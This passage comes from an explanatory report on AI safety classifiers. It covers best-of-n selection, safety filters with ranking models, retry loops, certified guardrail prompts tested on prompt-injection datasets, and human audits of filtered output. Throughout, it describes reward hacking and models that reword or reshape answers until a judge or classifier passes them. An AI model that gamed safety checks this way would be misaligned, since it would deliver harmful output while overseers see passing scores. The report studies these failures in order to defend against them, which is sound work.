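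A more realistic test used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. A reward model trained on human preferences served as the true reward. The proxies were small models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of its preferences, with a quarter of the labels corrupted in some runs. Where reward hacking appeared, tuning either n or λ recovered the peak true reward. In some cases the proxy disagreed with the true reward from the start, and the best setting was no selection. A team would not detect this from the proxy score, because it rises either way.

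### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, change the method to limit the damage from extra draws, whereas HedgeTune picks a stopping point for an existing method. Let ε² now be the scorer's average squared error on the chatbot's ordinary responses. Standard best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely, so the average squared error among returned responses is at most nε², and the average error is at most √n × ε. With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit on average error is 0.1 for n = 4, 0.4 for n = 64 and 0.8 for n = 256. The researchers construct cases in which the loss of true reward grows at about the same rate as this limit.

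Drawing too few responses is also a problem, because the batch may contain no good one. Even with the best choice of n, the loss can be of order ε^(2/3). A method called *inference-time pessimism* reduces this to order ε, which no method can improve on in general. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the loss falls from 0.046 to 0.01.

The method gives each response a weight of (score − c)/β, or zero if the score is below c, and sets c so that the average weight is 1. It then accepts each new draw with probability proportional to its weight. For scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and β = 0.2, c is 0.33 and the four responses have relative chances of 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. A larger β makes these chances more even. Because the weights grow linearly rather than exponentially with the score, a very high score has less influence than under soft best-of-n with a large λ.

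For a fixed β, the guarantee on true reward holds once the number of draws is large enough. Performance can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level, and the best β depends on the scorer's error, which a team would have to estimate. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while accuracy under the pessimistic method kept rising or levelled off. This test measured true reward by whether the answer was correct, so the result does not depend on a second reward model.

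### Caution about unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method too conservative, because it holds back unusual responses even when they are better. Instead, they lower the scores of individual responses. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the chatbot's typical responses. The network's prediction error is larger on unfamiliar text, so they subtract a multiple of that error from each response's reward score and pick the response with the highest result. They call this penalty *caution*.

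They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 draws per question. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

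The small network was trained only on GSM8K, so the harder competition problems in MATH-500 and the varied reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard were unlike its training data. On both benchmarks, selecting responses by caution alone, without the reward model's scores, gave the best results. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model's scores were so unreliable that selecting by them cut accuracy to almost zero.

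In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, but the caution penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, the penalty raised a short, correct answer from 976th to first. The wrong answer also ignored the required format, so part of the improvement may come from favouring the expected format rather than from judging the mathematics better. The penalty depends on the reward model's own features. When the researchers used features from a randomly initialised network instead, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, while caution reached 81.0% in the same experiment.

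Yu and colleagues expect the method to work for safety too, but they did not test this. It should help when false passes look strange, such as text full of odd symbols that happens to score well. It would do little about the dangerous medical advice in a calm, clinical tone if the chatbot often writes that way, because the small network will have learned to predict such text and the penalty will be small.

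## Experiments on filtering for safety and then ranking

Wachi and colleagues measured harm, which the best-of-n experiments above did not. They used the pipeline in which a safety classifier filters N responses and a separate model ranks those that pass, with the system refusing if none pass. Their work is the most direct test so far of whether a fixed classifier stays reliable as a system draws more responses.

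*Safety hacking*, in their sense, means that the user receives a false pass. A refusal never counts.

### Contamination and amplification

Safety hacking has two stages. In the first, *contamination*, the classifier passes some harmful responses. In the second, *amplification*, the ranking model ranks them above the harmless responses that also passed.

Contamination, the share of passed responses that are harmful, is um/s in the retry formula. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives error rates for Llama Guard 3, the filter in Wachi and colleagues' main experiment. Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of a curated set of violations and blocked 9% of harmless texts. At those rates, if a third of the responses to a prompt were harmful, contamination would be 7.6%. On attacks that plant instructions in the data an AI agent reads, the filter missed 46% and blocked 10% of harmless cases, which would raise contamination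 to 20% for the same prompt.

For a given prompt, picking at random from the pool would keep the rate of harm at this level, as a retry loop does, but ranking can raise or lower it.

### The chance that a false pass wins

Wachi and colleagues derive limits on this chance for any number of draws. For a given ranking score t, let g be the probability that a single draw is harmless, passes the filter and scores above t, and let h be the same probability for a harmful draw. A harmful response is certain to rank first if, among the N draws, at least one harmful response and no harmless response passes the filter and scores above t.

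The probability that no draw is of the harmless kind is (1 − g)^N. The probability that no draw is of either kind is (1 − g − h)^N. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the cases with no high-scoring harmless response and at least one high-scoring harmful one, so

P(safety hacking) ≥ (1 − g)^N − (1 − g − h)^N.

With g = 0.5%, h = 1% and N = 100, the probability is at least 39%. The same reasoning with the roles reversed gives an upper limit of 85%. Each choice of t gives a different pair of limits, and the tightest ones apply.

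If t is the highest score that a harmless passed response can get, g is zero and the lower limit becomes 1 − (1 − h)^N. If 1% of draws are harmful passed responses that outscore every harmless one, the system returns one of them with probability at least 0.63 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 500.

A classifier can have excellent average accuracy and still fail in this way. Suppose only 0.1% of draws are false passes, but the ranking model scores them above all other responses. The system then returns a false pass 6% of the time with 64 draws and 95% of the time with 3,000. Testing the classifier on random responses would reveal the 0.1% rate but not how the ranking model scores the false passes.

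As N grows without limit, safety hacking becomes certain if, among responses that pass the filter, harmful ones are sufficiently more common than harmless ones at the very top of the ranking. As in Yano and colleagues' analysis of best-of-n, this can happen if the ranking model's errors are normally distributed and vary more for harmful responses that pass than for harmless ones. If the condition holds for only 5% of prompts, for example, the overall rate of safety hacking eventually reaches at least 5%.

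### A toy problem

Wachi and colleagues first simulated a case that met this condition. Each draw had a 39% chance of being harmless and passing the filter, a 1% chance of being harmful and passing, and a 60% chance of failing. The true quality was 0.8 for harmless responses that passed and 0.2 for harmful ones that passed. The ranking model's score was the true quality plus a random error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for harmless responses and 1.0 for harmful ones.

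The rate of safety hacking among returned responses rose from 0.023 with one draw to 0.9996 with 8,192 draws, while average true quality fell from 0.79 to 0.20. In 8,192 draws, about 3,200 harmless responses and only about 80 harmful ones pass the filter, but the top score is typically about 2.6 among the harmful responses and about 1.5 among the harmless ones.

Several variations confirmed the cause. When the system picked at random from the passed responses, the rate stayed near its starting level. When the ranking errors had the same spread for harmful and harmless responses, the rate fell to zero by 32 draws, because the harmless responses were better and the ranking model scored them higher. Without any false passes, the rate was zero throughout. Drawing many responses is therefore harmful only when some of them are false passes that the ranking model overrates. The simulation can't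 show how often this happens with real models.

### The experiment with language models

For a realistic test, the researchers took 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests and drew 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chatbot released in 2024. The filter, Llama Guard 3, passed responses with a safety score of at least 0.95. The researchers treated another model, the classifier that comes with the HarmBench benchmark of harmful requests, as the standard for true safety. All rates below are shares of returned responses, averaged over 100 random orders of the draws.

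The researchers ranked the responses that passed the safety filter with one of two public reward models, Beaver and Skywork. With Beaver, safety hacking rose from 9.1% at one draw to 13.4% at 256. With Skywork, it fell to 6.8%.

To explain the reversal, they split safety hacking into two cases. In the first, every response that passes the safety filter is harmful, so the ranking model has no harmless one to choose. In the second, both harmful and harmless responses pass, but the ranking model puts a harmful one first.

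| | One draw | 256 draws, Beaver | 256 draws, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only harmful responses passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Both kinds passed and a harmful one ranked first | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

More draws help in the first case, because a harmless response is more likely to turn up among them. Both ranking models benefit equally from this, since they received the same responses from the same filter, so the whole difference between them comes from the second case. Among the responses that passed the filter, Beaver gave its highest scores more often to harmful ones than to harmless ones, and Skywork did the opposite. Beaver may reward detailed, compliant answers, which would tend to place a harmful answer above a refusal, but the experiment did not test this.

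The share of prompts that end in an accepted response is the same for Beaver and Skywork, because the ranking model only chooses among responses that have already passed. A team that watched this pass rate could not distinguish a system that returns harmful responses 13.4% of the time from one that does so 6.8% of the time. The team could not rely on Beaver's own scores to detect the problem either, because they rose with N while the returned responses got lower marks from GPT-5 mini, the language model the researchers asked to judge safety and helpfulness together.

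The researchers repeated the Beaver test with the smallest ShieldGemma as the filter, setting its threshold to pass about the same share of responses as Llama Guard 3. Safety hacking rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, but the increase is small relative to the standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, so it is weak evidence on its own. The mix of cases changed more clearly, as those with only harmful responses fell from 12.1% to 1.0% and those in which a harmful response beat a harmless one rose from zero to 13.8%. When both harmful and harmless responses passed the filter, a harmful one ranked first 35% of the time.

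These effects are far smaller than in the toy problem. Drawing 256 responses multiplied harm by about 1.5 with Beaver and Llama Guard 3, compared with more than 40 in the simulation. Harm fell with Skywork, but it could still rise at larger N, because a few harmful responses that pass the filter could have extreme scores and be ranked first.

### Constrained pessimistic sampling

Wachi and colleagues also tested a softer way of choosing from the pool. The method clips the ranking scores to a fixed range of width R, then picks one of the passed responses at random using Huang and colleagues' pessimistic weights, which average 1 and become more even as β grows.

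If κ is the contamination of the pool, the rate of safety hacking for a prompt differs from κ by at most

√((R/β) κ(1 − κ)).

This upper limit does not depend on N, so extra draws cannot drive the rate to 100% as they can with plain ranking. No weight can exceed 1 + R/β, which gives a simpler upper limit of (1 + R/β)κ on the rate. The simpler limit is the tighter of the two whenever it is below 100%.

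In the toy problem, κ was 2.5% and R was 4. With β = 1, the formula above caps the rate at 34% and the simpler limit caps it at 12.5%. The observed rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every number of draws. With β = 0.02, it reached 15% at 8,192 draws.

Pessimistic sampling did worse than plain ranking in the Skywork test, returning harmful responses 8.7% of the time compared with 6.8%. Skywork tended to rank harmless responses first, so choosing its top-scoring response made a false pass less likely. Pessimistic sampling weakens the ranking model's influence, whether good or bad, and cannot remove false passes from the pool. It limits the harm from a ranking model that favors false passes, but a team needs trusted labels on some returned responses to find out whether its model does.

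### How far the result carries

The prompts were all harmful requests, so everyday traffic is unlikely to produce a rate of 9% or 13%. The experiment also used only one chatbot, and both filters now have successors. The pattern of the two cases probably carries over to other systems better than the percentages do.

A larger uncertainty is the accuracy of the HarmBench classifier, which is the standard for judging the responses. No people labelled them, and the researchers say they do not treat the classifier as ground truth. As in the best-of-n experiments, mistakes that the classifier shares with the filter go undetected. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports a blind spot shared by several safety judges and argues for audits that don't rely on such judges. The comparison of Beaver with Skywork is more reliable than the absolute rates because the same labels apply to both. It could still mislead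 if one of them favours a style of writing that the classifier mislabels.

Like the retry formula, the theory requires independent draws, so it doesn't cover a loop in which the chatbot sees why its last attempt failed. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such loops amplify a filter's errors more strongly, but say their results do not establish this.

### Retries that reveal the verdict

Feedback lowers u, the chance that a draw is harmful, if the chatbot removes the harm, and raises the false-pass rate m if the chatbot only changes the wording. Here is what each would do to the hard prompts from the earlier retry example, with invented figures for the effect of feedback:

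| | u | m | Draws that pass | Harm among passed responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without feedback | 95% | 5% | 10% | 49% |
| Feedback removes harm | 50% | 5% | 52% | 5% |
| Feedback changes only the wording | 95% | 50% | 52% | 91% |

Both kinds of feedback raise the pass rate about fivefold, so a higher pass rate isn't enough to tell which kind occurred. It is also unclear whether feedback is generally riskier than selection. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares selecting outputs, revising prompts and training a model's weights against a flawed evaluator, and finds no universal ranking of their vulnerability. The outcome depends partly on which responses the evaluator scores wrongly.

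Researchers first documented the problem in 2024 and called it *in-context reward hacking*. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one language model act as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay using a written rubric and suggested changes, and the author then rewrote it. They repeated this cycle five times for each of 23 essays. Three people then graded every version without seeing the dialogue.

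With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. People and the judge agreed strongly only on grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising by the end. Pan and colleagues also summarize another experiment from that year, in which a model rewrote tweets to get more engagement and the tweets became more toxic.

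As a control in the essay experiment, a second copy of the judge scored each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, and its scores were close to the human ones. The gap between the original judge's scores and the human scores also lost statistical significance when the author and judge saw different amounts of the history. A guard model that assesses each attempt separately is more like the second copy, so this source of inflation should matter less for it. It matters more if a team prompts its chatbot to check its own answers within one conversation.

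More recent models still follow wrong feedback. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 184 programming problems in which two of the visible tests had swapped answers. After each attempt, the model saw one failed test and could revise its program. Every model's accuracy on hidden, correct tests fell over the rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got steadily worse, although it had improved steadily when the visible tests were right. Typically, the model concluded that it had misunderstood the problem and solved a different one, and most of the bad edits were not obvious tricks.

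A wrong test in this experiment is like a false block, since it rejects a correct program. With a wrong test, a loop that retried until every visible test passed could only end with a wrong program or give up. Similarly, a chatbot might keep rewriting a harmless answer until the safety classifier accepts it. The study shows that such rewriting can make a good answer worse, but not that it makes the answer harmful. Chen and colleagues also found that adding examples of wrong feedback to training can help. One small model's accuracy fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over the rounds before this change, and rose from 47.7% to 50.5% after it.

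The quality of the check seems to matter a lot. In *FormalJudge* (2026), AI agents revised their actions over three rounds. With feedback from checks written in Dafny, a language for proving that programs meet a specification, Claude Opus 4.5's safety accuracy rose 29 percentage points to 99.8%. Refinement by a language model without structured feedback lowered the score. Another approach is to repair the rubric used to judge answers. In *Specification Self-Correction*, Gallego (2025) found that models exploited flaws in written rubrics in 50–70% of cases. Having the model criticize its own answer, fix the rubric and answer again cut the rate by over 90%. This could help with a classifier whose policy is supplied as text, such as ShieldGemma, but not with errors in a classifier's weights. The method also lets the model being tested edit the rule it has to meet.

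The closest match to a safety reask loop comes from Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, a paper by the makers of the tool it tests. The tool scores responses on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and transparency. The researchers took 426 responses with overall scores below 7 out of 10 and tried to repair each one in up to three rounds:

| Method | Reached the threshold | Usefulness, out of 5 |
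|---|---|---|
| Retry without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| Same model, with the tool's feedback | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| Separate safety-tuned model rewrites the response | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The tool that generated the feedback was also used to check whether the repair had worked, so the gain from 49.1% to 60.3% could reflect real improvement, wording better suited to the tool, or both. Verma and colleagues say a study with human judges is still needed. Scores from the tool's fast and thorough modes correlated at only 0.46. The experiment has little bearing on harm because only 0.9% of the original responses failed on safety, while more than 90% failed on transparency.

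A loop can also use the classifier's score without giving the chatbot written feedback. Saglam and Kalogerias (*Test-Time Safety Alignment*, 2026) make small random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, measure how OpenAI's moderation score for the response changes, and adjust those numbers to lower it. They stop once the highest category score is below 0.1. On 2,000 disguised harmful requests, this reduced the number of flagged responses from 218 to zero for Llama 3.1 8B and from 278 to 59 for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest chatbot tested.

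The experiment used the same score to guide the search, end it and measure its success. The result of zero therefore shows that the search almost always found a response with a low score, and it would be the same if some of those responses had been wrongly scored as safe. Most of the improvement may still be real, since the search usually took only one or two steps and these chatbots already tend to refuse harmful requests.

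*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), an earlier test of the same method, checked its results with a second classifier. Saglam and Kalogerias used the method to lower scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, and the share of prompts for which GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 63.9% to 0.3%. When they scored the results with Detoxify, a different classifier, the method still gave lower toxicity than rival methods at similar fluency. This is evidence that a short search can make text less toxic, not merely lower one classifier's score. But the search averaged about three steps and stopped as soon as the score dropped below 0.5, and the continuations were only 20 tokens long. Offensive wording is also easier to confirm with a second classifier than harmful advice in polite language.

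## An experiment on tuning guardrail prompts with a protected test set

Jawad and colleagues tuned the classifier against a fixed set of labelled texts, whereas the experiments on selection and retries kept the classifier fixed and varied the responses. Their classifier is an AI judge, a general-purpose language model that answers BLOCK or ALLOW according to a system prompt. Such a judge gives no score, and some hosted models do not provide the word probabilities a developer could use to calculate one. Without a threshold to adjust, the developer can only change the prompt.

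The goal is to allow as much harmless text as possible while keeping the *missed-attack rate* below a target α. This rate is the share of texts that the judge should block but allows, so it corresponds to m in the retry formula. The researchers set α at 10%, 20% or 30%, and accepted a 10% risk that the procedure would certify a prompt whose missed-attack rate exceeds α.

The experiment used four datasets. Two of them, BIPIA and Deepset, contain prompt injections, text written to override a system's instructions. The injections are hidden in outside documents in BIPIA and appear in user messages in Deepset. The other two contain chatbot responses, some of which leak a confidential system prompt or personal data. The researchers split each dataset at random, using 20% to write guardrail prompts, 60% to certify them and 20% for a final test.

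### Certifying a fixed list of prompts

The simpler procedure, CPS (certified prompt search), finishes writing its prompts before it tests any of them:

1. Draw 20 random samples from the training data and run an automatic prompt writer on each, which gives 20 candidates.
2. Count the attacks that each candidate misses in the certification set, and compute an upper limit on its true missed-attack rate.
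3. Keep the candidates whose limit is at or below α.
4. Return the one that allows the most harmless certification texts, or nothing if no candidate qualifies.

Steps 2 and 3 come from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), a general method for choosing a model's settings with a guarantee on its errors. A developer can choose any certified setting, even by looking at the same data again, because the guarantee covers all of them at once.

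The upper limit is a Clopper–Pearson bound. If a prompt misses k of m attacks, the limit is the rate q at which k or fewer misses would have a small probability β:

Σ C(m, j) q^j (1 − q)^(m−j) = β, summed over j from 0 to k.

If the true rate is above this limit, a result as good as the observed one has a probability below β. With 20 candidates, CPS sets β to 0.10/20, or 0.005, so the chance that any of the 20 limits is too low is at most 10%.

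Deepset's certification set has 149 attacks. A prompt that misses five of them has an observed miss rate of 3.4% and a limit of 9.2%, so CPS can certify it for the 10% target. A prompt that misses six has a limit of 10.2% and fails. If the team had tested only one candidate, β would be 0.10 and the prompt could miss nine and still pass.

When the certification set has more attacks, a prompt can miss more of them and still qualify. BIPIA's set has 903, so each of 20 candidates can miss up to 67, or 7.4%, and still meet the 10% target. Stricter targets need far more data. Certifying a missed-attack rate of 1% with 20 candidates would take at least 528 labelled attacks, even if the prompt caught every one.

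### Rewriting prompts between tests

CPS fails if none of its 20 candidates is good enough. The second procedure, CRISP, uses the test results to write better candidates. It runs for up to 20 rounds and makes up to two rewrites in each. One rewrite starts from a certified prompt and tries to allow harmless texts that the prompt wrongly blocked. The other starts from an uncertified prompt and tries to block attacks that the prompt missed. The rewriting model gets a few examples of each kind of text, all from the training data.

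Because each new prompt depends on earlier results, the correction for a fixed list of 20 prompts no longer works. CRISP therefore uses the certification attacks only through Guess-and-Check, which either confirms a limit computed from the training data or replaces it with a coarsely rounded one. CRISP does not use the harmless certification texts until the final choice.

As with the Ladder, the proof covers every prompt the search might have written. Jawad and colleagues divide the 10% failure probability among all possible sequences of replies, each of which leads to exactly one next prompt.

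In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use the same idea for AI agents that revise a system over many rounds. Their agent learns only which revision, if any, the evaluator accepted. In an experiment on classifying forest cover, up to 20.7% of the revisions accepted by existing methods were not real improvements, compared with none of those accepted by their method. Their method's final accuracy was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

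CRISP's protection limits how many prompts it can certify on small datasets, because each check leaves less of the failure probability for later ones. Deepset has only 58 training attacks. After four checks, even a prompt that catches all 58 gets a training limit of at least 10.6%. If the target is 10%, CRISP rejects that prompt without consulting the certification set, so it can certify at most four prompts in this setting, however many it writes.

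### Missed attacks and harmless traffic

The researchers tested both procedures with two small OpenAI models as judges, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.4-mini. Each cell below gives the share of harmless test texts that the certified prompt allowed, with its missed-attack rate in brackets:

| Judge and dataset | Procedure | 10% target | 20% target | 30% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, BIPIA | CPS | 84% (6%) | 86% (12%) | 88% (25%) |
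| | CRISP | 58% (2%) | 86% (11%) | 86% (20%) |
| gpt-4o-mini, Deepset | CPS | none | 97% (5%) | 96% (16%) |
| | CRISP | 83% (2%) | 95% (13%) | 96% (11%) |
| gpt-5.4-mini, BIPIA | CPS | none | none | 86% (17%) |
| | CRISP | 78% (1%) | 85% (14%) | 89% (18%) |
| gpt-5.4-mini, Deepset | CPS | none | 99% (9%) | 100% (15%) |
| | CRISP | 94% (4%) | 99% (5%) | 100% (9%) |

Every certified prompt stayed within its target on the test data. CPS found no prompt to certify in four of the twelve settings, while CRISP certified one in all twelve. In the eight settings where both succeeded, CRISP's prompt allowed more harmless text in one and CPS's did in three. CRISP's feedback therefore helped it find a prompt that qualified, but not a more permissive one.

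Prompts that met strict targets on BIPIA blocked many harmless texts. With gpt-5.4-mini, the researchers' starting prompt blocked 7% of harmless texts but missed 38% of attacks. CRISP's certified prompts blocked 11% of harmless texts at the 30% target and 22% at the 10% target. With gpt-4o-mini and the 10% target, CRISP's prompt blocked 42% of harmless texts. CPS met the same target with the same judge while blocking only 16%, so most of the harmless texts CRISP blocked could have been allowed.

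A certified prompt can allow at least as much harmless text as one from ordinary prompt tuning. ProTeGi, an automatic prompt writer that offers no guarantee, produced a prompt for gpt-5.4-mini that missed 15% of BIPIA attacks and allowed 78% of harmless texts. CRISP's prompt for the 20% target missed 14% and allowed 85%.

The two response datasets more closely resemble the loops that screen a chatbot's answers. With gpt-5.4-mini and a 30% target for missed violations, the certified prompts missed 8% to 22%. They allowed 96% or 97% of harmless responses in the personal-data test, but only 60% (CRISP) or 78% (CPS) in the test for leaked system prompts. The three automatic prompt writers without a guarantee also missed less than 30% of violations in both tests, so the benefit of certification here was the guarantee.

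These results come from one random split of each dataset, and Deepset's test set has only 55 attacks. In an appendix, Jawad and colleagues repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random splits of BIPIA, with gpt-4o-mini as the judge and ten rounds of search. At the 20% target, CRISP certified a prompt on 49 splits, and all 49 prompts met the target on test data. At the 30% target, the prompts for all 50 splits did. The guarantee would have allowed about five failures in 50. The average missed-attack rates were 9% and 15%, about half the targets, so the procedure is conservative. But all the splits draw on one pool of about 3,000 texts, so they are weaker evidence than 50 separate datasets would be.

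Another appendix varies the length of the search on BIPIA with gpt-5.4-mini. At the 20% target, one rewrite produced a certified prompt, but that prompt allowed only 50% of harmless test texts. The share rose to 82% after five rounds and 83% after ten, and CRISP still selected the same prompt after 40. At the 30% target, the share stopped rising after ten rounds, at 84%. Continuing from 20 rounds to 40 reduced missed attacks from 24% to 16%. These were single runs, but they suggest that a short search achieves most of the gain.

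The experiment supports the guarantee, but it doesn't measure how much overfitting Guess-and-Check prevented, because the researchers did not test a version of CRISP that reads exact results from the certification set.

### A guarantee about false passes

The same mathematics can produce a much weaker kind of certificate. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) certifies prompts for the chatbot itself, chosen from a fixed list. In one example, an organisation requires that at least 92.5% of responses have a toxicity score below 0.05. If another model supplies that score, the certificate guarantees only how often responses score below the threshold, and it would hold even if some of those responses were toxic.

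Jawad and colleagues' guarantee limits false passes instead, because it is based on labelled texts. It is only as reliable as those labels, and it covers only the kinds of text in the dataset. In the personal-data test, for example, the researchers kept responses that violated privacy and responses labelled safe, but discarded responses with other kinds of harm.

Limiting the share of attacks a judge misses also does not limit the share of passed responses that are harmful, which follows from the retry formula. If a judge misses 10% of harmful responses and blocks 16% of harmless ones, 69% of the responses it passes on the hard prompts from the retry example are harmful.

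### Changes in traffic, judge or chatbot

The guarantee assumes that future texts come from the same population as the certification set. Suppose a judge misses 2% of attacks in ordinary prose and 40% of attacks in computer code. If a tenth of attacks are in code, it misses 5.8% overall. If half are, it misses 21%, although its prompt and weights are unchanged. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found that one detector of prompt injections caught only 43.5% of those in code but nearly all of those elsewhere. *PromptOps* (2026) calls the loss of agreement with human policy caused by such a change in the texts "judge drift", and points out that it can happen without any change in the judge.

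Certificates for other tasks have failed in the same way. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) certified limits on a language model's errors in tasks such as answering questions and extracting names, then applied them to different datasets. Where the model's basic error rate was above the target, the limits failed in 14 of 16 transfers.

Replacing the judge also invalidates the certificate, because the same prompt can work differently in another model. Jawad and colleagues' starting prompt missed 60% of BIPIA attacks with gpt-4o-mini and 38% with gpt-5.4-mini. On Deepset, the newer model did worse, missing 35% of attacks compared with 29% for the older one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three upgrades of models that score research proposals. Two upgrades made scores more lenient on average, and after one of these, the model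 gave 93% of proposals the same score. A team therefore has to certify its prompt again after an upgrade, and should pin the version of a hosted judge.

Tuning a chatbot against the certified judge also changes the traffic, shifting it towards answers the judge gets wrong. Suppose the judge misses 3% of dangerous medical advice when the style is blunt and 90% when it is calm and clinical. If 5% of the dangerous answers are clinical, the judge misses 7.4% overall and could be certified for the 10% target. The team then keeps whichever versions of the chatbot pass the judge most often, until 80% of the remaining dangerous answers are clinical. The judge now misses 73% of all dangerous answers. The certificate was correct for the chatbot's original answers, but it doesn't apply to the answers produced after tuning.

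Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, point out that guarantees like those of Learn then Test do not directly apply when a model keeps learning from data it helped to produce. A guarantee for that case has to account for how much the model has changed. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, do this by limiting how much more likely any response can be under the new model than under an older model known to be safe. They set the limit using labelled responses from the older model and enforce it by rejecting some of the new model's responses.

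For example, if no response can become more than three times as likely, false passes can rise from 0.5% of all responses to at most 1.5%. Editing a chatbot's instructions doesn't by itself limit how much more likely a response can become. A team that edits them can label a fresh sample of the final chatbot's responses and certify the judge again on that sample.

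## Checking passed responses with people and other classifiers

Fresh human labels can also measure how much harm remains among the responses that pass, which a pass rate does not show. Two early studies collected such labels for systems that resample text until a classifier accepts it. In both, people found less harm after filtering than before.

### Human ratings of detoxified text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried to stop a 1.4-billion-parameter language model from writing toxic text. They scored its training documents with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, and removed the high-scoring ones. The strictest cutoff left 22% of the documents. At generation, the system sampled up to four continuations of a prompt, stopping when a separate classifier scored one below 0.01. If none scored that low, it returned the lowest-scoring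 of the four.

To measure the effect, they drew 25 continuations per prompt from each system and scored them with Perspective. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5:

| System | Ordinary prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest training filter | 17% | 41% |
| Filter at generation | 5% | 31% |
| Both filters | 1% | 8% |

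The researchers then had people rate 300 continuations from each system, with at least three raters for each. Human-rated toxicity fell as well, and systems with lower average Perspective scores generally had lower human ratings. But after strong filtering, people judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Many of these were about particular groups of people. With the strictest training filter, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

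As a hypothetical example, suppose Perspective flags 500 of 10,000 unfiltered texts, and 400 of those 500 are toxic. Filtering removes all but 8 of the toxic texts but only half of the 100 harmless ones. Flags fall from 500 to 58, and the share of flags that are correct falls from 80% to 14%. If the team then makes another change that cuts flags to 20, that change may remove only harmless text.

The metric is then no longer a useful guide to further work, but it has not overstated safety. The mistakes that Welbl and colleagues found are false blocks, which make the pass rate too low. The classifier would overstate safety if it gave low scores to toxic text. The falling human ratings are some evidence against that, at least for a loop with only four draws. This evidence is limited because the researchers picked many high-scoring texts for rating. They corrected for this with weights, but they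 still rated a smaller share of low-scoring texts, where false passes would be, than a random sample would have included.

Filtering also did harm that neither toxicity measure captured. The models trained on filtered documents became worse at predicting text in general, especially text about marginalised ethnic groups and tweets in African-American English. Filtering at generation seemed to affect all groups about equally, but Welbl and colleagues prove that their test could hardly have detected a difference. If a filter accepts a given text with probability at least a, it can raise the model's average prediction loss on that text by at most −ln(a)/n per token, where n is the text's length in tokens. A filter that accepted texts about actresses only 1% of the time would add at most 0.05 per token to the loss on a 100-token text, compared with the model's ordinary loss of about 2.4.

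### A strict filter for injuries

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured much more precisely how much harm remained after filtering. The researchers, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a language model three sentences of a fan fiction story and had it write a fourth. A classifier rejected any continuation that seemed to describe a new or worse injury. The model generated new continuations until one passed or it reached the limit of 100.

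The researchers made the classifier as strict as they could without making the stories worse. Contractors compared filtered and unfiltered continuations in pairs and chose the better one, and the researchers picked the strictest threshold at which the filtered text would still win nearly half the time. At that threshold, the classifier accepted a continuation only if its estimated probability of injury was below about 0.2%. It blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations, but the loop could draw another.

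People then labelled 100,033 continuations of randomly chosen story excerpts. Before filtering, 2.4% described an injury. The table compares the first classifier with one that had also trained on examples written to fool it, a method called *adversarial training*:

| | First classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated harm among passed responses | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |
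| 95% interval | 0 to 0.0070% | 0 to 0.0056% |
| Harmless text blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time for a contractor to find a false pass, using software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The first classifier therefore cut harm by a factor of about 800. This figure is uncertain because it depends on two misses, only one of which the researchers judged to be a clear injury. They also say their intervals are probably too narrow. Treating the misses as a simple count among roughly 73,000 accepted continuations gives an upper limit of about 0.01% for the miss rate.

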